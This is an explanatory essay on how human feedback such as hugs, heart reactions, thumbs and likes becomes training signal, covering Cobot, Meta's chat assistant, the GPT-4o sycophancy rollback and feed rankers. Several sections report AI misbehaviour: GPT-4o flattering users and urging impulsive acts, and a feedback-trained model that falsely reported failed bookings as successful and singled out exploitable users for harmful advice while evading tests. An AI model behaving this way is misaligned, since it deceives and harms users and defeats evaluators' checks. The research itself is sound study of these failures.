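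For each user, Cobot stored a weight for every pairing of a feature with an action. A positive weight made the action more likely when the feature was present. All the weights started at 0, which gave each action a probability of 1/9, or about 11%. Isbell and colleagues used a variant of the policy-gradient method. A simplified version with only the always-on feature is

π(a) = e^{w_a} / Σ_b e^{w_b}

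w_a ← w_a + α · r · (1 − π(a)) for the action taken

w_b ← w_b − α · r · π(b) for each of the others

Here w_a is the weight for action a and π(a) is its probability. Suppose the learning rate α is 0.1 and a user types "reward" once after a roll call, so the reward r is 1. The weight for that kind of roll call rises by 0.089 and the other eight weights each fall by 0.011, which raises the roll call's probability from 11.1% to 12.1%. A "punish" instead would have lowered it to 10.2%. If a hug were worth half as much as a "reward", it would change the weights by half as much.

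Cobot then mixed the policies of whoever was in the room. The researchers had several reasons for not learning one policy for everybody. People's tastes clearly differed. Cobot also had to learn quickly from fewer than 700 training examples a month, because users would lose interest if their training had no visible effect. And the researchers expected, correctly, that a few enthusiasts would do much of the training, and didn't want them to dominate.

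For the method of mixing, they cite Shelton's *Balancing Multiple Sources of Reward in Reinforcement Learning*. Shelton imagines a home entertainment system that each resident can reward with a dial. A resident who habitually turns the dial twice as far as another shouldn't get twice the control over the television. Shelton would therefore give each person a limited vote on what the system does, however large their rewards. If one user's policy chose roll calls 99% of the time, another's chose all nine actions equally often, and their votes counted the same, Cobot would choose roll calls about 61% of the time when both were present.

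### What Cobot learned

Between 10 May and 10 October 2000, Cobot took 63,123 of these actions. Users rewarded or punished only 3,171 of them, about one in twenty, which the researchers called events. Of the 254 users who gave feedback, 218 responded to 20 actions or fewer, and only 15 responded to 50 or more.

For most users, the policy stayed close to picking actions at random. They had given Cobot too little feedback to reveal strong preferences, and may not have had any. The clearest exception was User M, who responded to 594 actions. The policy for User M chose roll calls with probability 0.99. User S, who responded to 69 actions, preferred remarks about the room, and the policy chose them with probability 0.38, more than three times the rate of a random policy.

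These policies matched the rewards the two users had given, but this is mainly a check that the algorithm worked, since it was designed to produce such a match. Cobot's behaviour in the room is more informative. It shifted strongly towards roll calls when User M came in and became more even again when User M left.

A few policies also depended on the situation. User O seemed to dislike roll calls mainly when there had already been several. User P followed Cobot to its own room, trained it there alone, and appeared to want different things from it there than in the Living Room. The researchers thought these patterns fit what they had seen of the users, but they describe that evidence as anecdotal. They also note that nobody could really repeat the experiment, because it took place in a living community.

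### The same hug before and after

Isbell, Shelton and colleagues (2000) mention in *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* that users had been hugging and spanking Cobot long before it could learn from this. Before 10 May, Cobot might have responded to a hug by hugging back and adding one to its tally of who hugs whom. From that date, a hug was also a small positive number that made Cobot more likely to repeat its last unprompted action, even if the user meant nothing different by it.

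The change was in the program, which now had a fixed rule that turned certain verbs into numbers, a learning algorithm that used those numbers to adjust a policy, and a definite action to credit with each number. Under most of the rival accounts of reward, these hugs would count as rewards, although Cobot probably didn't aim at them, since its policy was a table of weights that didn't represent reward.

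Isbell and colleagues nevertheless write that they did not have "a fixed, consistent reward function". They mean that people's tastes drifted. LambdaMOO users valued novelty highly, and a roll call that earned a hug in May might have irritated them by August. The rule that assigned a number to a hug stayed the same, but the users who decided when to hug were part of Cobot's environment, and their tastes kept changing.

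### Jokes and misdirected hugs

The rule counted every spank as disapproval, although LambdaMOO's users often spanked each other playfully. *Cobot in LambdaMOO* (Isbell, Kearns and colleagues, 2006) includes a log in which Cobot greets a user named Ratman, who takes it over his knee and spanks it. Elsewhere Ratman puts on a membership badge for the Official Church of Cobot, so it is hard to say what reward value his spanks should have had.

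Learning a separate policy for each user doesn't solve this problem if a spank is negative for everyone. Someone who spanked Cobot affectionately after each roll call would have taught it to avoid roll calls around them. The researchers knew that a verb's meaning could depend on who used it. "Zap", which gives another user a static shock, was a friendly greeting from some people and a sign of extreme displeasure from others. A separate part of Cobot learned how to respond to such verbs by watching how other users responded to the same person, but the reward function apparently treated a verb the same way whoever used it.

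Some feedback was credited to a choice it wasn't about. Cobot still answered questions and returned hugs throughout the experiment, and it never announced which of its actions it was learning from. Suppose it proposed a discussion of politics, and a minute later someone asked for their social statistics, liked the answer and hugged it. The hug would have counted in favour of discussing politics, or of silence if Cobot's last choice had been to stay silent.

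Isbell and colleagues treat these errors as noise, which is fair if stray hugs follow all nine actions equally often, because they then favour no action in the long run. But most users responded to 20 actions or fewer, so a few stray hugs could easily have outweighed their real preferences. The errors would also have biased the rewards if they had followed some actions more often than others. For example, if remarks about the room reminded people to ask for their statistics, Cobot would have credited those remarks with hugs meant for the statistics.

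### When users stop responding

Cobot's average reward went down, although a rising average is the usual sign that reinforcement learning is working. The total amount of feedback, counting positive and negative together, also fell, so users hadn't simply switched from hugging Cobot to spanking it.

Isbell and colleagues thought that drifting tastes were part of the explanation, and that satisfied users had also stopped bothering to respond. Users M and S both gave less feedback over time, even though Cobot had learned what they liked. The researchers call this strong evidence, but it comes from only two users, and either could have been content with Cobot or just tired of training it. The pattern does seem to be common. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that feedback in a later training study also rose early on and then fell dramatically.

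MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) provide better evidence that people respond to improvement in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. They asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a goal by the shortest route that avoided certain squares. For two rounds, each worker's dog walked straight through the forbidden squares, took a safe but roundabout route, or took the best route. In the third round, every worker saw the roundabout route. On a scale from −50 to 50, workers gave the first step of that route an average of 9.8 if their dog had previously walked through the forbidden squares, −18.3 if it had always taken the roundabout route, and −10.8 if it had taken the best route. Fatigue can't easily explain why one group praised the step while the others punished it.

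MacGlashan and colleagues propose that people's feedback resembles what reinforcement learning researchers call the advantage of an action:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the return expected after taking action a in situation s, and V(s) is the return expected from that situation under the learner's current policy. Suppose a user values one kind of roll call at 1 and everything else at 0, and only the immediate result matters. When Cobot picks actions at random, V is 0.11 and the advantage of that roll call is 0.89. Once Cobot picks it 99% of the time, the advantage is 0.01. A user whose feedback matched the advantage would therefore give almost none once Cobot had learned what they wanted, and the falling average would be a sign of success.

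But silence can also mean disapproval. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, classified 227 sessions in which people trained a virtual agent. In 125 of them, the trainer usually rewarded correct actions and ignored wrong ones. In 93, the trainer usually responded to both, and in 6, the trainer usually punished wrong actions and ignored correct ones. The remaining 3 trainers rarely responded at all. In their model, the probability of silence is

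P(silence | correct) = (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋

P(silence | wrong) = εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋

where ε is the chance that the trainer misjudges the action, and μ₊ and μ₋ are the chances that the trainer stays silent after judging it correct or wrong. Take a trainer who mostly gives rewards, with μ₊ = 0.1, μ₋ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05. Silence then has a probability of 0.14 after a correct action and 0.86 after a wrong one. If the learner began with even odds that its action was correct, silence should lower that to 14%. If the trainer mostly gives punishments, so that the values of μ₊ and μ₋ are swapped, the same silence should raise it to 86%.

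Instructions can also change what silence means. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) describes work by Cederborg and colleagues, who told trainers that the agent would take their silence as either positive or negative. To perform well, the agent had to interpret silence the way trainers had been told it would. The Living Room was also much busier than a training session. Cobot got no feedback on about 95% of its actions, and in many of those cases people were probably talking to each other and had no opinion of what it did.

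The damage from misreading silence depends on the learning rule. In the simplified rule above, a reward of 0 leaves the weights unchanged. A program that keeps a running average of its rewards would lower its estimate each time nobody responded. With a learning rate of 0.1, ten silences in a row would take an estimate from 1 to 0.35, so a satisfied user who stopped responding would gradually undo their own training. MacGlashan and colleagues describe a robot that could unlearn good behaviour because its learning method, TAMER, made no allowance for trainers who praise less as the learner improves.

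## Chat assistants trained on thumbs and heart reactions

A heart or thumbs-up on a chat assistant's answer usually trains a reward model, whose predictions then train the assistant, whereas Cobot's learning rule used a hug directly as a number.

### From a heart to a change in the weights

Suppose the baker asks Meta's chat assistant why her loaf collapsed, likes the answer and reacts with a heart. Meta logs the heart along with the conversation, but her next answer comes from the same weights as before.

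*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta used heart reactions. Users gave hearts to only about one message in a thousand, so the researchers built a training set of a million conversations and deliberately raised the share with hearts to 10%. Each example contained up to ten turns of conversation, the user's latest message, the assistant's answer and a label of 1 for a heart or 0 for no heart. Most people never react to anything, so a 0 didn't mean that the user disliked the answer.

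A fairly small language model then learned to predict the label. Its output for each answer is a probability p, and training reduces the loss

L = −[s log p + (1 − s) log(1 − p)]

where s is the label. The effect is to push the model's underlying score for an answer up or down in proportion to s − p. If the reward model gave the baker's answer p = 0.1 and she gave it a heart, the push is 0.9 upwards. The same prediction for an answer without a heart produces a push of 0.1 downwards. Nine silences therefore cancel one heart, and a reward model that couldn't tell answers apart would settle on 0.1, the share of hearts in its training set. The difference s − p is a prediction error, but it corrects a forecast of what users will do, not the assistant's estimate of its own future reward.

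Han and colleagues tested their reward model, P[Love], on later conversations. It ranked a randomly chosen answer with a heart above a randomly chosen one without a heart about 85% of the time.

To train the assistant, the researchers had it write four new answers to each prompt. A reward model scored them, and the update made the assistant more likely to write the highest-scoring one. Suppose 1% of its answers contain the word "bye" and the reward model always prefers those. The chance that at least one answer in four contains it is 1 − 0.99⁴, or 3.9%, so "bye" is almost four times as common in the answers the assistant learns from. The process then repeats with the updated assistant. A penalty for drifting too far from the original model slows the increase.

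Training took about 10,000 steps of 128 items each. If each item was one prompt, the assistant wrote about five million answers, and no user saw any of them. The score used to train it was always a reward model's prediction. The baker's heart reaction was one of 100,000 in the reward model's training set, and it could affect the assistant only by changing those predictions.

Companies also choose which conversations to learn from. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes another Meta project, which builds chat characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The project removes conversations that fail privacy or safety checks, thins out near-duplicates and limits any one character to 3% of the data. Han and colleagues filtered much less. They noticed that P[Love] sometimes gave lower scores to proper refusals, because people rarely give a heart to an assistant that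 has just refused them. Removing unsafe examples barely helped, so they relied on a separate safety reward to counteract this.

### More hearts and more goodbyes

Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to still be using the assistant in their second week. The correlation was slightly stronger than for thumbs-ups, but it may exist because people who already like the assistant both give hearts and come back.

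The researchers combined P[Love] with a reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, both trained on the judgements of paid annotators. Each reward model had its own set of prompts. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3, while the weight on P[Love] was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. They then randomly assigned real users to the three assistants this produced, each of which answered at least a million prompts.

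| Weight on hearts | Hearts per million answers | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 1,000 | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | about 1,097 | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | about 1,280 | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The two heart-trained versions got 9.7% and 28% more hearts than the first version. The smaller gain is rather uncertain, because its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.7% to 18.7% and the calculation treats every prompt as independent, even though one person may send many. The larger gain is much more certain. But hearts rose by less than the reward model's average P[Love] score, which went up by 18% and 33%, so the model overestimated how much users would love some responses.

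The assistants became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Some heart-trained versions also said goodbye at the wrong time. One answered a greeting by saying how nice it had been to chat, and the version with the most weight on hearts repeatedly said goodbye to someone typing gibberish. This happened because people often gave a heart as they left, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The end of a pleasant conversation, rather than the word itself, might explain this, but the reward model could not separate the two.

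P[Love] was also poor at distinguishing factual answers from non-factual ones. Users did give hearts to factual answers they thought were correct, but a baker who asks why her loaf collapsed may not know whether the answer is right, and her heart reaction shows only that she liked it. A warm but wrong answer could easily score higher than a dry, correct one. Han and colleagues concluded that P[Love] was probably useful only for improving tone.

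Nie and colleagues went further and decided that models of user reactions were unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning. They found that people skip the thumbs-up when an assistant asks a clarifying question and give it to the final answer, which trains a reward model to rate long answers above clarifying questions. People also give thumbs-ups at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. The ratio of positive to negative reactions also varies so much between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation, that a reward model can score well by identifying the use and ignoring the quality of the answer.

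Their system still uses thumbs. It generates several answers to a user's message and ranks them partly by a prediction of the thumbs-up. The assistant is then trained to imitate the best answers. A click can therefore change an assistant's weights through supervised learning, without the prediction being used as a reward in the reinforcement learning stage.

Rewards based on paid judgements have the same underlying problem as rewards based on clicks. Nie and colleagues' main reward came from annotators. On prompts from real users, the reward model scored their twelfth version's answers higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, but a measure of how much people used the product fell by 2.9%. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning.

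### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, or prone to telling people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

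OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. OpenAI doesn't explain how it used thumbs to score new answers, which no user had rated, but the obvious way is a reward model like Meta's.

OpenAI believes that the update's changes, taken together, weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. A signal can lose influence without changing if its share of the total weight falls. Suppose the baker asks whether to borrow heavily and open three more shops. A frank answer scores 1.0 on the primary signal and 0.3 on predicted thumbs, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight, the frank answer scores higher overall, 0.86 to 0.66. If it has 50%, the flattering answer scores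 higher, 0.75 to 0.65. These numbers are invented, as OpenAI didn't publish its weights.

Thumbs also helped to get the update released. Before a launch, OpenAI gives a new model to a small number of users and looks at their thumbs ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and how much they use it. These results were good, though some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and launched anyway. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* quotes a *New York Times* report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns, and that the company overruled them when tests showed users kept coming back. This seems to me the most avoidable part of the failure, because a test that counts clicks will favour flattery if people's clicks do.

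On the night of 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a conversation. The next day it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. It has since retired GPT-4o and says that its successor, GPT-5, cut sycophancy by more than two-thirds, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*.

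The cause of the flattery is uncertain. OpenAI first said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo*. In a longer account, OpenAI gave an "early assessment" that blamed a combination of changes, including ones to memory and to the freshness of the data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI reported no comparison with a version that lacked only the thumbs signal, so nobody outside the company can say how much of the flattery came from thumbs.

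OpenAI published better evidence about a later problem, its models' unusually frequent mentions of goblins and gremlins. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) traces much of this to a reward for following ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. When researchers compared answers to the same task, the reward tended to favour those that mentioned goblins or gremlins in 76.2% of the datasets they checked. OpenAI published no similar audit of the thumbs signal.

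### Simulated users who reward bad advice

Experiments with simulated users can isolate the effect of ratings without exposing real people to a harmful assistant. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from language models that played the users. Their training method uses the ratings directly, without a separate reward model, to make answers with a thumbs-up more likely and answers with a thumbs-down less likely.

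The original model behaved well in almost all the test situations, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The model learned to encourage drug use or theft when simulated users wanted it to. When users asked it to book a ticket and the booking tool failed, it learned to say the booking had succeeded, because users couldn't see the error and rated honest reports of it poorly.

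In another version of the therapy conversations, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and gave them harmful advice, while treating almost everyone else appropriately. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to detect the change.

The researchers also used a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lies about bookings, but the assistant began talking people out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

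These results are good evidence that training can find and exploit bad ratings, even rare ones. They can't show how many real users would give such ratings, because the researchers decided what the simulated users would reward.

### How much flattery comes from ratings

Two studies from late 2026 suggest that ratings only partly explain sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three families of open models after each stage of training. These stages include supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and later preference training, in which it learns from pairs of answers, one preferred to the other. Across nine comparisons, sycophancy scores after fine-tuning were already at least 92% of those after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

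This is a serious problem for the view that preference training is the main source of sycophancy in general. It is weaker evidence about GPT-4o, because the open models learned from pairs of answers rather than from thumbs in live conversations. A model can also be sycophantic before it is trained on any ratings and become more so because of them.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined the ratings themselves. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers to their own questions, the preferred answer was more agreeable than its rival 28.4% of the time and less agreeable 19.8% of the time. The rest were ties. Much of this preference was reasonable, since agreeing with a correct claim isn't sycophancy. But when users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the gap in favour of agreement grew to 23.4 points.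 For the same kind of claim, a dataset from annotators in five countries showed a 2.3-point gap in favour of the less agreeable answer. Chatbot Arena's voters are probably more like the people who click thumbs, which is a reason to worry that thumbs in particular reward sycophancy.

Even a modest bias can have a large effect after training. In the standard mathematical version, training maximises the average reward minus β times a measure of drift from the original model. The best policy under that rule satisfies

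new odds of agreeing = old odds × e^(Δ/β)

where Δ is how much more reward agreement earns. Suppose an assistant agrees with a false claim 20% of the time, so the odds are 0.25, and agreement earns 0.1 more than correction. With β = 0.1, the odds rise to 0.68 and the assistant agrees 40% of the time. With β = 0.05, which allows more drift, it agrees 65% of the time.

Preference training can increase or reduce sycophancy, depending on the sign of Δ. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) reports that this kind of tilt in the reward predicted which way a model's behaviour would drift. That fits Yang and colleagues' mixed results.

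### Whether the assistant wants thumbs-ups

Most of the behaviour in these cases can be explained by training having strengthened habits that scored well. This is simpler than the explanation people sometimes give, that the assistant wants thumbs-ups, although training on predicted thumbs could produce such an aim.

The repeated goodbyes from Meta's assistant look like a habit. Someone typing gibberish is unlikely to give a fifth farewell a heart, and an assistant that was planning to collect hearts would do better to find out what the person wanted. The goblin mentions in OpenAI's models also look like a habit, because OpenAI rewarded them only under the Nerdy personality, but they became more common without it too.

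Some changes during training don't need a reward. Nie and colleagues hid all emojis from their reward model so it couldn't reward them, but the average number of emojis still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The assistant was copying the style of earlier turns in the conversation.

The best case that a model wants thumbs-ups comes from Williams and colleagues' simulations, where the model changed its behaviour according to who would reward it. But a model can learn "encourage this kind of user" as a rule without representing thumbs at all, so this behaviour need not be strategic. When the researchers let a trained model write out its reasoning before it answered, it almost always justified its harmful advice as being for the user's own good. It was often willing to manipulate people for their supposed benefit, and occasionally gave openly harmful motives. The researchers acknowledge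 that written reasoning may not reflect what produces a model's answers, so this doesn't settle whether the model wants thumbs-ups.

A better test would apply Højmark and colleagues' method to users, by teaching one copy of an assistant that users give thumbs-ups for blunt criticism and another copy that users give them for praise. If the assistant is trying to get thumbs-ups, the first copy should become blunter, but if it only has a habit of flattery, both copies should flatter about equally.

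## Feeds ranked by predicted likes

When a stranger likes the baker's photograph, the agent that learns from the like may be the ranking program that put the photograph in the stranger's feed. Both the stranger and the baker are part of that program's environment.

Whether a like is a reward for this program depends on how its engineers use likes in training. They can train the program to predict likes, to make single choices that get likes, or to maximize a long-run total that includes likes. Likes are rewards in the textbook sense only in the last two cases, because the first doesn't teach the program to get more likes.

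### Likes as labels

A model trained by supervised learning predicts the probability p that a particular reader will like a particular post. Training reduces a loss that is −log p if she likes the post and −log(1 − p) if she doesn't, the same loss that Meta used for heart reactions.

The loss is small whenever the prediction is right, whether or not the reader likes the post. It is about 0.01 if the model gives the loaf a 1% chance of a like and the reader scrolls past, and also if the model gives it a 99% chance and she likes it. On a platform where nobody ever liked anything, the model could predict 0 every time and have no loss, while an agent with likes as its reward would get the lowest possible total reward. A like used as a label is not a reward, because training pushes the model to predict likes accurately rather than to increase them.

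### How X turns predictions into a ranking

Predictions alone don't put posts in order. X (2026), in the notes to its published code, describes how its For You feed does this. A model called Phoenix predicts the chance that a reader will take each of many actions, and the system combines these into a score:

score = Σ (weight of action × predicted chance of action)

X published its working weights on 13 August 2026. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report on the release, lists 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply and −43.2 for "not interested", the nearest thing to a dislike. By early December, the weight for a like had risen to 0.708 and the weight for "not interested" had fallen to −55.72, according to Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, one user's reading of the latest code.

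Suppose the feed compares the baker's loaf with a post arguing that sourdough is overrated. The chances below are invented, the weights come from X, and the December scores assume that an ordinary reply still counts for 5.

| Post | Like | Reply | "Not interested" | August score | December score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loaf | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.057 | 0.065 |
| Argument | 4% | 4% | 0.3% | 0.090 | 0.061 |

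For the loaf in August, the sum is 0.5 × 0.10 + 5 × 0.01 − 43.2 × 0.001. The argument scores higher than the loaf that month, even though the reader is less than half as likely to like it, because replies have ten times the weight of likes. In December the loaf scores slightly higher, although neither the posts nor the reader has changed.

X then adjusts the scores. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, and posts from accounts the reader doesn't follow keep 75%, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post about the August code.

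X's weights multiply the predicted chance that a particular reader will do something, not the number of likes or reports the post already has. The weight for reporting a post is −234, which is 468 times the size of the weight for a like, so a 0.1% chance that the reader reports the post cancels a 46.8% chance that she likes it. Many people mistakenly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes, and X's developers added a note to the code the next day to correct this. Reports need a large weight to affect the score much because readers are on average more than a thousand times less likely to report a post than to like it.

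X also limits which responses count, whereas Cobot had no filter for misdirected hugs. Antipov writes that a negative response affects X's ranking only if the post reached that person through the home feed. If a group shares a link in a chat and everyone opens it to report the post, those reports shouldn't have the same effect.

An actual like can reach X's model in two ways. First, it joins the reader's history, which Phoenix takes as an input. According to Social Media Today's *X Publishes AI-Powered Algorithm Code*, the version released in January 2026 used the last 128 posts she had engaged with. The like is an observation here, because it can change her next feed without changing the model's weights. Second, it can become a label when X next trains the model.

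### What X's code releases changed

X, then called Twitter, first published its ranking weights in 2023. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists 0.5 for a like and 13.5 for a reply. PostEverywhere, a company that sells posting software, lists −74 for negative feedback and −369 for a report. In August 2026, a like had the same weight as in 2023, but a reply had less than half its 2023 weight.

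In September 2025, X's older code repository, *the algorithm*, still listed a neural network called the heavy ranker for ordering posts. The January 2026 release replaced that design with Phoenix, which X adapted from its Grok language model. X says it has removed every hand-engineered feature, meaning engineers no longer tell the model which facts about a post matter. In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), researchers said the January code didn't offer a useful kind of transparency.

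The May 2026 release added a small trained model that outsiders could run. The August release was much more useful because it included the working weights, the filters and the code that trains Phoenix. X has kept adjusting the weights since then. The weight for "not interested" went from −43.2 to −47.52 in late September, −52.272 in mid-October and −53.07 in early November, before reaching its December value. In October, Elon Musk announced a model that better predicts how long someone will look at a post, but X hasn't disclosed how much this counts relative to likes, according to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm*.

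### Whether X's score is a reward

X's formula looks a lot like a reward function. Suppose a reward function gave 0.5 when the reader liked a post, 5 when she replied and −43.2 when she clicked "not interested". The expected reward from showing her a post would then be

E[reward] = 0.5 × P(like) + 5 × P(reply) − 43.2 × P(not interested)

This is the score in the example. An agent with this reward and a discount rate of 0, which makes only the next post matter, would pick the post with the highest score before X's later adjustments.

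Phoenix learns to predict accurately, and X's engineers set the weights in a configuration file. Neither process makes the system better at collecting the total. An observer could reasonably say that X's feed acts as if likes were a small reward, but the model is trained on likes as labels.

This difference matters when a prediction is wrong. Suppose the model predicts that posts about rye bread have almost no chance of being liked. The feed then hardly ever shows them, so it gets few labels that could correct the mistake. Training the model to predict likes does not train the system to show posts just to find out whether people like them.

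### Likes as the payoff of one choice

A contextual bandit is a learning problem in which an agent sees a situation, makes one choice and receives a payoff for that choice alone. It then faces a new situation, which its choice hasn't affected. The name comes from slot machines, or one-armed bandits, which pay out only on the arm the gambler pulls. The agent looks for the policy π that maximises

J(π) = E[r(x, a)]

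where x is the situation, a is the action that π picks in it and r is the payoff. If r is 1 for a like and 0 otherwise, the like is a reward. The agent has a reason to try the occasional rye loaf, because a few wasted slots now may reveal a post that earns many likes later.

X's code contains a small bandit of this kind, which *A Like Is Worth 0.5* reports is off by default. If turned on, it would help choose which little-seen post to lift to around fifteenth or sixteenth place in the feed. The program draws a plausible like rate for each candidate at random from a probability distribution, then picks the post with the highest draw. Suppose one post has 2 likes from 10 views and another has 150 from 1,000. The first post's true rate could easily be 8% or 35%, so its draws vary widely. The second post's draws stay close to 15%, so the first post sometimes beats it and sometimes doesn't.

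Platforms often train such agents on old logs rather than on live readers. This causes a problem, because the logs record what happened under an earlier policy. A post that the earlier policy showed constantly will have collected many likes even if it is mediocre. The usual remedy is to multiply each reward by

ω = π(a | x) / π_b(a | x)

where π_b is the earlier policy, known as the behaviour policy. If the earlier policy showed the loaf 10% of the time and the new one would show it 30% of the time, a like for the loaf counts three times.

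*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) shows the effect of this correction in a simulation with ten items, where item number i earns a reward of i, so item 10 is the best. The earlier policy mostly showed the worst items, picking item 1 ten times as often as item 10. A learner with the correction still learns to choose item 10. An uncorrected learner chooses each item in proportion to its reward times its frequency in the logs, which gives 13.6% for each of items 5 and 6 and only 4.5% for item 10.

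### Likes as part of a long-run total

A bandit ignores what its choice does to the rest of a reader's visit. Full reinforcement learning takes this into account by maximising the expected return:

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Suppose the feed can show a post with a 10% chance of a like, after which the reader usually leaves, or one with an 8% chance that tends to keep her reading. If the expected value of later likes after the second post is 0.05 and the discount factor γ is 0.9, that post's value is 0.08 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.125, compared with about 0.10 for the first. A bandit shows the first post because it maximizes only the immediate chance of a like, while an agent that maximizes long-run likes shows the second.

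YouTube's 2019 recommender is a well-known early example. Minmin Chen and colleagues described it in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, which also contains the ten-item simulation. REINFORCE is the simple policy-gradient rule from Turner's argument, with the return in place of the single reward. The "top-K" correction accounts for YouTube showing several videos at once. In another simulation, one item earned 10, the next earned 9 and the rest earned 1. The standard method chose the best item almost every time, which makes poor use of the second slot if there is room for two. The corrected version split its choices roughly 60 to 40 between the two best.

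The survey reports that YouTube's system improved in stages, first with the correction for old logs and then with the top-K version. Each stage became the baseline for the next, so adding up the gains would be wrong.

The correction becomes harder to use over a long visit. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) describes an agent that, like many, can learn only from recorded sessions. It corrects for several steps by multiplying their ratios together. If the new policy is three times as likely as the old one to make each of four choices, the combined ratio is 81, and one session that went well by chance can dominate the training.

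### A long-run recommender tested on 40 million users

*RecoMind* (2025) is an unusually direct test of whether looking beyond the next click helps. It compared two policies on a video streaming platform with 40 million users. The baseline recommended the video with the highest predicted immediate reward, measured by the chance that the viewer would save it. A save is an engagement signal similar to a like. The reinforcement learning policy recommended the video with the highest Q-value, or expected return.

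Both policies worked in real time, so they chose only among videos that a separate retrieval system had already picked. Compared with the baseline, the reinforcement learning policy increased the number of videos watched by 8.85%, saves by 3.69%, and watches of at least ten seconds by 15.81%.

The policy got more saves overall, even though it gave up some chances of an immediate save. Viewing grew faster than saving, so saves per video watched fell by nearly 5%. An agent that maximises a total should accept fewer saves per video if people watch enough extra videos. It is less clear that viewers were more satisfied. More saves are a good sign, but ten seconds is a short time to count as a long watch, and people can watch more without being glad they did.

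### Rewards in generative recommenders

Several newer recommenders generate item identifiers piece by piece, much as a language model generates words. Engineers can train them on past behaviour first and add a reward afterwards, which lets them compare the two stages of training.

*GenRec* (2026) tested two versions of a model at the Chinese retailer JD, one with supervised training alone and one with reinforcement learning added. The supervised version raised clicks by 8.5% and transactions by 7.3% over the existing system. With reinforcement learning, the gains were 9.5% and 8.7%. Most of the improvement therefore came before the model was trained on a reward.

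*OneRec Technical Report* (2025) found that a generator trained partly by reinforcement learning roughly matched the existing system at Kuaishou, a video company, with time spent in the main app up by only 0.01%. When a reward model was also used to choose among the generator's finished recommendations, the gain was 0.54%.

*Reward Guided Decoding for Generative Recommendation* (2026) describes a system on Kuaishou's live-streaming service in which a reward model for clicks steers the generator as it produces recommendations, without changing the generator's weights. In a two-week test, the click rate rose by 0.392% and viewing time by 0.689%. The predicted click is a reward on the account that starts from an agent's goals, because the system is designed to increase it. It is not a reward on Turner's account, which requires a reward to change the learner.

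A higher predicted reward doesn't always mean more engagement. *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation* (2026) reports that one training method improved some reward scores in offline tests but had no significant effect on the main engagement measures with real users. A second method, which limited each update to examples where the reward model seemed reliable, raised viewing time by 0.23% in a separate live test. The first result fits Meta's experience with hearts, where the reward model's scores rose by more than the hearts did.

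### When the same click means different things

All of these systems give a click the same value whoever makes it. *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)* (2022) argues that this is a mistake because people use clicks and other implicit signals in different ways. Recommenders usually rely on such signals, especially clicks, because likes and dislikes are rare.

Suppose Ana replies to 30% of the posts she enjoys and 5% of the others, while Ben, who mostly replies to complain, replies to 5% of the posts he enjoys and 30% of the others. Both enjoy half of what they see. If Ana replies to a post, there is an 86% chance that she enjoyed it, compared with 14% for Ben. A feed that counts every reply as +5 will tend to show Ben posts that annoy him.

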